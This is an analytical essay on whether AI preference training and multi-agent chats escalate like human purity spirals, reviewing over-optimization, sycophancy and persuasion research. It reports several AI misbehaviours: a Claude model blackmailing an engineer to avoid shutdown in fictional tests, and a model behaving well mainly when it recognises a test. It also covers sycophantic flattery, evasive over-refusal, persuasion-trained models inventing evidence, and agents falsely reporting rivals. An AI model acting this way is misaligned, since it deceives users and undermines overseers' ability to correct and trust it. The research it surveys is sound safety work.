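The following illustration is original, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the strength of the commitment displayed in a model's answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 5 and a variance, σ², of 1. Suppose also that the score rises in a straight line, by a points for each extra unit of display. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(a × strength ÷ β) produces another bell curve of the same width, with its center higher by

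aσ² ÷ β.

If a is 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that judges will pick the stronger of two answers one unit apart only 55 percent of the time. Yet if β is 0.1, training raises the average strength from 5 to 7. The reference model gave an answer stronger than 8 about once in 740 tries, and the new model does so about once in six.

If the developer trains again with the same scores and the same reference model, the average stays at 7, because that is already the best trade-off between score and penalty. But if the developer makes the new model the reference, the penalty applies only to departures from 7, and the average moves to 9, then to 11 if the developer repeats this.

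The result is different if judges think an answer can be too zealous. Suppose the score is highest at a strength of 8 and falls by 0.05 times the square of the distance from 8. The table gives the average strength of display after each number of rounds:

| Rounds | Score keeps rising, reference fixed | Score keeps rising, reference replaced each round | Score peaks at 8, reference replaced each round |
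|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 25 | 7.7 |

With a peak at 8, a model that started at 11 would come down toward 8. Its answers would also become more alike with every round, and after ten rounds their standard deviation would be 0.3 instead of 1.

Drift therefore continues endlessly only if the score never stops rising and the reference model keeps moving. The first requirement is close to Haynes's condition for a purity spiral, that the shared value has no upper limit. Moving the reference model removes the penalty in stages. Ten rounds at a β of 0.1, with a new reference each time, end exactly where a single round with the original reference would end at a β of 0.01.

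Real training would not follow these lines for long, because an answer has room for only so many professions of principle and training usually stops before it reaches the mathematical optimum. The reward model's score is also unlikely to keep rising in a straight line for answers far from those it was trained on.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a learned score too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as imperfect copies, then trained language models to get high scores from the copies.

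The copies' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. In a simpler procedure, the language model wrote n answers and the copy picked the best one. There the gold score closely followed the formula

d(A − Bd),

where d is the square root of the divergence and A and B depend on the quality of the copy. By this formula the gold score peaks when d reaches A ÷ 2B, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the method developers more often use to adjust a model, produced a slower decline.

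If a copy's errors were independent noise, like performing skill in the earlier example of commitment and display, the gold score would rise more slowly than the copy's score but would never fall. Because it does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be distributed differently or that something else is going wrong. Hard optimization may find unusual answers that the copy badly overrates. Montagnes and Wolton's model of purges has a similar turning point, beyond which more violence no longer helps the ruler choose better subordinates.

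Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The divergence penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the language model from going as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment used models that are now old and small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it on a larger scale. A judge with 70 billion parameters chose between pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, making up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. They found that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

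√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. While K is smaller than log M, allowing more divergence brings more improvement. Beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and the developer risks over-optimization. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results.

The limit rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of divergence, and doubling the greatest possible gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In the illustration with a moving reference, the model is 2 nats from the original after one round, 8 after two and 18 after three. If the rule held exactly, 300,000 comparisons would support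 about 12.6 nats, so the model would pass the limit in the third round. Aouad and colleagues give a rule of proportion, though, not an exact limit, and it also depends on how much comparisons for one request reveal about others.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a simulated judge compared the latest model's answers, and a new reward model learned from the judge's choices. Over-optimization tended to shrink from one round to the next, and keeping all the old comparisons helped a lot, but a little over-optimization remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

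Wolf and colleagues also varied the starting point of each round. Some runs went back to the original model, and others continued from the latest one and were penalized only for moving away from that new starting point. The second approach is close to replacing the reference in the illustration. Going back to the original was reliable, while runs that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Results were worst when runs continued from the latest model and the reward model was trained on only a sample of the old and new comparisons.

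Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues proposed. These methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula from Gao and colleagues' work also fits them. Smaller models, and models with less room to diverge from the reference, relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not cure the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Length is a plausible stand-in for displays of commitment, since it is easy to see and easy for a model to produce. If the comparison holds, a strict penalty on diverging from the reference might limit that divergence while making the model depend more on superficial displays.

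In the experiments with a gold score, that score was correct by definition, so they show what happens when a reward model copies its judges badly, not what happens when the judges themselves reward zeal. New comparisons can correct a bad copy, because a judge who sees an absurd answer can reject it. But if the judges always prefer the more zealous answer, new comparisons will confirm that preference, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce it more closely.

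### Harsh, evasive and flattering answers

The clearest early example of excess in a principled direction is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), which replaced human judges of harmlessness with a language model. The model read two answers and a written principle, such as to prefer the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and estimated which answer fit the principle better. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these judgments with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

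Models that the researchers trained too long on the resulting scores could be overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions. These models also added stock phrases to most of their answers to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea, called it deeply harmful and then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The harshness resembles a purity spiral more than the reassurance does, but both could result from training too long on a score that rewards visible signs of goodness.

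Bai and colleagues improved the answers by changing how they were judged. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, which amounts to giving the score a peak. They also found that when the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent, and models trained on those judgments gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked better. The Bradley–Terry formula may explain this, since a 99 percent preference implies a gap of 4.6 points between two answers, whereas a 60 percent preference implies a gap of only 0.4. In the illustration, this would reduce the slope a, and with it the drift per round, by a factor of about eleven.

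Bai and colleagues judged these improvements by reading the answers, not with a formal measure, so they can't say how much each change helped. But no Jacobin could have applied a similar remedy, because nobody could limit how strongly the galleries cheered.

The instructions to human judges also affected whether training rewarded evasion. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the less harmful of two answers. Refusing is the safest response by that standard, and many of the resulting models answered sensitive questions with canned evasions such as "I can't answer that." For the 2022 comparisons, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. Under the new instructions, the older kind of model scored worse on harmlessness in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The models trained on written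 principles were almost never evasive. This shows that judges can penalize excess caution when told to, although results from 2022 don't show how often current models needlessly refuse requests.

Flattery became a more public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, gave the model new instructions on the night of 27 April to try to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

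OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including scores for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main score subtracts one point for each unit of flattery and the users' score adds two. If the users' score has 20 percent of the weight, each unit of flattery loses 0.4 points overall. At 40 percent, it gains 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage flattery even though only the weights have changed.

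Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes from the company's first statement, which said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous."

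Like Trujillo's courtiers, the model produced the praise that earned a reward. But ordinary users do not usually demand more flattery from a chatbot each month, and OpenAI described a single shift, not a series of rising bids. The direction of the error also depended on the user, because a sycophantic model has no extreme position of its own. It may make an angry person angrier, but it will support a cautious person's caution. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and an independent study of the training scores might have assigned the blame differently.

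Developers can also train against sycophancy once they measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark, longer conversations and models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten failures already had public tests. In April 2025 OpenAI was researching related problems but had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the release.

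### Whether training changes more than the display

Training a model to sound committed may not change how it behaves during other tasks. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) by trying to correct a known failure. In a fictional test, a Claude model working as an email assistant learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sometimes blackmailed him. Other scenarios let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

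Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. The rate of misconduct across three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. Nearly tripling the amount of this text lowered the rate to about 1 percent.

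A much smaller set of conversations produced the same improvement. In these, users asked the model for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so the model itself had no temptation to resist. The advice totaled 3 million tokens, or word fragments, compared with 85 million for the largest set of direct examples. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

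In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Benefits from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the idea that training a model to display principle changes only the display. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on examples whose reasons were explanations written for the user, not the model's private reasoning, and this changed what the model did in different kinds of situations. However, they carefully chose the displays to be thoughtful, and did not test whether training on zealous or accusatory ones would carry over equally well.

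Other results support a more limited effect. After training, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. An earlier Claude model misbehaved much more in a fictional scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model had partly detached from the Claude character. If so, some of the training taught it how that character behaves without changing what it would do in another role.

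Training directly on the test also made it a worse guide to behavior elsewhere, because it improved the test results without reducing misconduct on separate measures. Signal inflation similarly made professions of loyalty a worse guide to actual loyalty once everyone knew which ones the audience expected.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and its rate of misconduct dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes this result to the model getting better at recognizing a test and choosing the most ethical action. When Anthropic researchers partly suppressed the internal pattern associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time, though some of that may be a side effect of altering its internal activations. The students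 who graded the lone dissenter in Willer and colleagues' experiments also behaved differently when they thought they had an audience.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues' account, which also comes from Anthropic. Both could be right if the successful methods are exceptions, or if they work in the situations Anthropic has tested but fail in others. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not fully understand why the methods work.

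### Drift without fear or ambition

The historical accounts of outbidding depend on motives such as ambition, fear and the wish to look sincere. The model in the illustration would drift without any of these motives, or any foresight, because judges slightly prefer stronger displays and the developer keeps resetting the reference.

This makes one part of the process easier in AI training than in a revolution, because selection can work on a system that is not trying to be selected. But it also removes some of the pressure that drove people to extremes. The six club members in the earlier example made stronger displays of commitment because they saw the expulsions coming, whereas a rejected answer cannot change in response before the next comparison. A model that recognizes tests might come closer to this kind of reaction, but Sonnet 4.5 apparently used that ability to choose the answer its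 developers would approve of, not to outdo a competitor.

A worker comparing two chatbot answers can also prefer the milder one without risking arrest, unlike a spectator in revolutionary Paris. The developer can also rewrite the instructions, reduce the judges' stated confidence or restore last month's model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The Jacobin Club could not be returned to an earlier state once its members were dead.

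None of the researchers cited here compares preference training with purity spirals, so the arguments for and against the comparison are inferred from their results. The best argument for it is that the conditions that could produce a spiral are common in training. Pairwise comparisons set no upper limit on the trait they reward, a preference as weak as 55 to 45 can change a model substantially, and some training methods use each new model as the starting point for the next. Bai and colleagues saw excessive harshness when they trained too long. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on visible reasons can change conduct. If future judges, human or AI, consistently took stronger professions of principle as evidence of better values, a model could unintentionally be trained to become more extreme in its actions as well as its words.

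But nobody has observed the whole sequence. Over-trained models became harsh, formulaic or evasive, and GPT-4o became flattering, but these failures went in different directions and developers corrected them. Wolf and colleagues found that new comparisons usually reduce over-optimization, whereas new rounds of denunciation often made revolutionary standards stricter. If scores rise with displays of commitment only up to a point and then fall, training produces moderation even after many rounds. Many judges probably score this way, since people tend to be annoyed by a sermon in answer to a simple question.

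Evidence about current models is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. About a year later, Lindsey noted that Claude and other AI models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Those failures are more serious than a lecture or a compliment, but they do not look like attempts to display more commitment than the previous answer did.

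I think the comparison with purity spirals is less apt when a developer checks for excess and returns to a fixed reference model than when nobody checks. OpenAI could have penalized flattery before releasing the new version of GPT-4o, but the users who tried it liked it, and the testers who felt uneasy had no score to weigh against the users' approval.

Researchers could test the comparison directly by training a model for several rounds with judges who always pick the more committed-sounding answer, replacing the reference model each round. They would train a second model the same way, but with judges who penalize excess. After each round, they would measure how severe each model's recommendations were on tasks unlike those in training, such as deciding how to punish a colleague's minor breach of the rules. If severity rose under the first judges but not the second, that would be evidence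 that selecting for displays of commitment can make a model's decisions harsher. If only the wording changed, the model would have learned to sound more committed without making harsher decisions.

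## Escalation among AI models that compete or converse

Outside preference training, models write advertisements and campaign messages for audiences that don't follow a developer's instructions, and they sometimes talk to one another for many turns without a person involved. Either situation could make them more extreme.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an AI agent in a simulated political club calls for the arrest of every moderate. Training may have made such calls more likely because audiences preferred them (audience selection). The other agents may have moved it to that position one message at a time (mutual influence). Or it may be imitating human zealots, because a user told it to play one or because the scene resembles stories in its training text.

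Mutual influence, selection and imitation would all produce much the same transcript, so researchers need comparisons to tell them apart. Escalation caused by mutual influence should disappear when the same agent works alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) includes this check, pairing every group discussion with a solo run of the same agents. Escalation caused by selection should persist when the agent is alone, because training has changed the model itself. Since any training can change a model, the fair comparison is with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages. Imitation should show in an agent's first message, before anyone has replied, and should weaken if researchers change the role or the setting but keep the question.

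### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two statements for the same candidate or two posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority chose. In a version called text feedback, the model was also trained to predict the audience's comments.

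GPT-4o then checked messages on new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
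|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.5 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media: win rate | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

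The election results come closest to revolutionary outbidding. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution." After training, it said the candidate was standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution." Voters preferred the trained model's message, which now named an enemy.

Most of the changes are small, though, and one goes the other way. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama became more popular on the same task while spreading less disinformation. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Qwen's own gain in vote share under that method was 2.4 points.

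The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. On average, populism still rose by 19 percent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Real people also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions 520 times out of 925. This is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal was real, but nobody ran the same test with voters. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalize a fabrication.

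I think this is evidence of selection by an audience, but only weak evidence of outbidding. Each message competed with another from the same model, and training happened only once, so no competitor could respond with a higher bid. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with copies trained on randomly chosen messages.

A later experiment suggests that escalation may not require rivals. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved toward conviction. With a stubborn juror, who began at a 10 percent probability of conviction, training raised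 the smallest model's average result from 59 to 96 percent. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

No other prosecutor was competing for the juror's approval. Training against a stubborn juror still made false information more common, with nearly every case containing some, compared with 73 percent after training against a neutral juror. Later versions of the model were worse at recognizing the same invented claims as false, so some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deceit. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones.

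Not every experiment finds this effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in deception, although Wei and colleagues trained for twice as long. Escalation can also reduce an agent's chance of winning. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another for work. When the instructions allowed deception, the agents deceived more but did not win more. One group of models won 80 percent of its contests when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 percent when they permitted it. If an audience responds this way to escalation, competition for its approval should stop short of extremes.

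### Discussion among models

Unlike groups of people, groups of language models often do not polarize during discussion. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compared the position each group of agents agreed on with its members' initial ratings. Across 24 configurations, the average shift was −0.09 scale points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The average was indistinguishable from zero, but some configurations must have shifted in one direction and some in the other. Having the agents express their values increased discussion but not polarization.

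*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found no echo chamber when two Republican agents or two Democratic agents debated alone. When a neutral agent joined, attitudes hardened on some topics, including illegal immigration for the Republicans and gun violence and abortion for the Democrats. Perhaps the partisans argued harder because they now had someone to persuade. But the effect may not be reliable, since it appeared only on certain topics.

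In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents rarely reversed a position they had stated, which may be one reason for the lack of polarization. One group's decision matched what its leader had thought beforehand, so the discussion does not appear to have escalated the outcome, even though the leader ended up with stronger views than any of the advisers.

Results from larger networks are harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports a polarization score of 0.78 for a network of interacting agents and 0.52 for an artificial network without interaction. The two networks contained different agents, so interaction may not explain the gap. The interacting agents also clustered less by political group, which is unexpected in an echo chamber.

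Evidence of conformity is stronger, but conformity can make a member more moderate as easily as more extreme, depending on the group's views. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one model among six other agents. Llama3-70B conformed 69.9 percent of the time when all six agreed and 32.6 percent when only three did. Qwen2-72B, however, conformed more often when five agreed than when all six did.

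*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models conform too, but often no more with ten other participants than with five. Group size mattered less than how close the group's answer was to the model's own. Models readily adopted close answers but hardly ever distant ones. The paper suggests that a group could therefore lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. Márquez thought that cults of personality had to build up this way. But the experiment measured only single steps, so it does not show that a model would follow the whole series.

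*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) raises a basic objection to experiments like these. It argues that most of the conformity appears without any speaker. If a model leans toward an answer merely because the answer is in the prompt, calling this peer pressure is a mistake.

Silence can have an effect of its own. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model groups in which some agents keep their disagreement to themselves. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if the rate at which agents withhold dissent is below

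γ ÷ (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and a is the rate at which they come to accept an answer they have stated. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, for example, the limit is 25 percent. Telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful. The model concerns right and wrong answers, not moderate and extreme ones, but a group that cannot correct a factual mistake is unlikely to correct a false accusation.

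In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent made another's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. This worked better on beliefs the target already held, and the change spread to related attitudes. However, the extremism began with the researchers, who had asked the first agent to radicalize the second.

### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case of models escalating together is a nonpolitical pattern that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which appeared when copies of Claude talked to each other. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Claude 4*, a set of notes on the release, says the pattern occurred in 90 to 100 percent of open-ended conversations. The copies thanked each other profusely and began discussing consciousness and mysticism. According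 to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about the experiments, they used Sanskrit terms and emojis and eventually produced pages that were blank except for periods.

Neither copy could win anything, and nobody would have punished a dull reply. The escalation probably needed only a tendency to answer warmth with slightly more warmth. Each message became the starting point for the next, so small increases added up, as small changes do when a developer keeps replacing the reference model. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in *Claude Finds God*, called this a feedback loop.

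Rodriguez reports that even some conversations that began adversarially drifted toward the same themes. The themes therefore seem to have come from the model, not from the opening positions as in human group polarization. Two copies of another model might drift toward other themes or not drift at all. Notes on a later system card, *Model Welfare Assessment*, list reduced spiritual behavior among the changes in Claude Mythos Preview, so the tendency does not appear to be permanent.

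A useful control would pair one copy of Claude with a partner that gives polite but flat replies, in a conversation of the same length. If Claude still became mystical, length alone could explain the drift. If not, the second copy's enthusiasm would be part of the cause.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026, a forum for AI agents only, called Moltbook, opened. Within days, agents had posted manifestos against humanity and founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. If the agents had arrived at these ideas by outdoing one another, Moltbook would be a large natural example of a purity spiral.

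Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of it. The forum's agents normally woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent that posted at irregular times had probably received a prompt from its owner. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posted every five hours, give or take one hour, would score 0.2. Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

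These figures are shares of agents, not of extreme posts. To find where the extreme content came from, Li traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. None of those agents was clearly autonomous. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent whose score of 0.88 was in the unclear range, so Li relied on a comparison of posts before and after a 44-hour shutdown caused by a security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, and anti-human content fell from 0.43 percent of posts to 0.06 percent.

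That fall is suggestive, but all six themes declined after the shutdown, including the phrase "my human," which Li attributes to the forum's own suggestions for posts. Some of the fads may have passed on their own. Li also gives conflicting accounts of whether human-operated or scheduled agents returned first after the shutdown, which weakens the main check on the method. Li had no set of posts whose origin was known.

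Other researchers disagree about how much people were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says that public traces alone cannot distinguish human prompting from agent autonomy. I find the second position more convincing. The site's database was open enough for people to post as any agent, and even an agent that ran on a regular schedule followed a personality file that its owner could write. Human prompting probably explains much of the extreme content, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

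The structure of the conversations is better evidence against a purity spiral. In Li's data, 97 percent of the anti-human content was in new posts rather than replies. This figure exaggerates the imbalance, because Li collected every post but complete threads for only about 12 percent of comments. Even if the missing comments contained anti-human content at the same rate as the collected ones, about four-fifths of it would still be in new posts. Agents also returned a comment only about 1 percent of the time. Competitors can outbid each other without replying, but they must notice each other's bids, and there is little sign that these agents did.

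### Loyalty and false enforcement

No study appears to have tested directly whether AI agents compete to prove their loyalty or engage in false enforcement. Several have tested parts of the process.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents went along with the policy in public. YS had told them in the prompts to try to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy, but without those statements the range was still 52 to 92 percent. When one agent then spoke out against the policy, few others followed for most models, although GPT-4o's groups shifted substantially in 48 percent of scenarios. This looks like preference falsification without the sudden collapses that Kuran described.

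But the prompt had also assigned the private opposition, so the agents were playing people with hidden doubts. YS counted neutral statements as conformity, though a neutral statement is far milder than a denunciation. The agents had no way to punish anyone.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), an audience made GPT-4o agents more likely to punish selfishness. The agents watched a player refuse to share $10 and could pay $2 to fine that player $6. When a future partner would learn of the decision, 64.8 percent imposed the fine, compared with 48.9 percent when it stayed private. Partners also trusted the punishers with more money. An audience had the same effect on Willer and colleagues' students, but nothing suggests that these agents privately approved of selfishness. An audience can also increase displays that punish nobody.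 In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026), agents chose to share a video expressing moral outrage 42 percent of the time when they had a social life and 29 percent when they did not.

Agents also sometimes make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents reported innocent competitors to get them removed. These agents were seeking an advantage rather than trying to look sincere.

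*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found some evidence against loyalty competition. Agents persecuted by their own group stopped identifying with it on all 15 models tested, and between 58 and 100 percent said they would leave. Agents who only watched the persecution of a fellow member also became less attached. Frightened Bolsheviks tended to show more devotion instead, but they could not leave the Soviet Union. Agents that cannot leave their group might also show more devotion.

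In the missing experiment, researchers would first ask agents privately, without assigning them any opinions, how severely a group should punish small mistakes. They would then put six agents with moderate views in a group that had adopted a harsh rule. In each round, every agent would propose a penalty and grade the other members' commitment. Some groups would remove the member with the lowest grade, some anyone below a fixed grade, and some a random member. Agents could not leave voluntarily.

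If agents are competing over loyalty, the penalties they propose should keep rising when the lowest-graded member is removed, level off when removal depends on a fixed standard, and rise least when removal is random. To detect false enforcement, the researchers would make half the grades public and keep the other half secret. An agent that privately opposed the rule but gave the rule's critics low grades only in public would be acting like the students Willer and colleagues studied.

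Running each agent alone for the same number of rounds would show how much of any increase came from the other agents. Researchers should set the experiment in an ordinary office as well as a revolutionary club, because a model's training data may include stories about how revolutionary clubs end. They should also avoid asking agents to play human characters. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that several models overestimate how much people enforce norms, so agents imitating humans might punish too readily even when they have no need to prove their loyalty. Researchers could then train a model on the proposals of the agents that survived and test it alone. If it recommended harsher penalties than a copy trained on randomly chosen proposals, the purge would have changed the model's behavior outside the conversation too.
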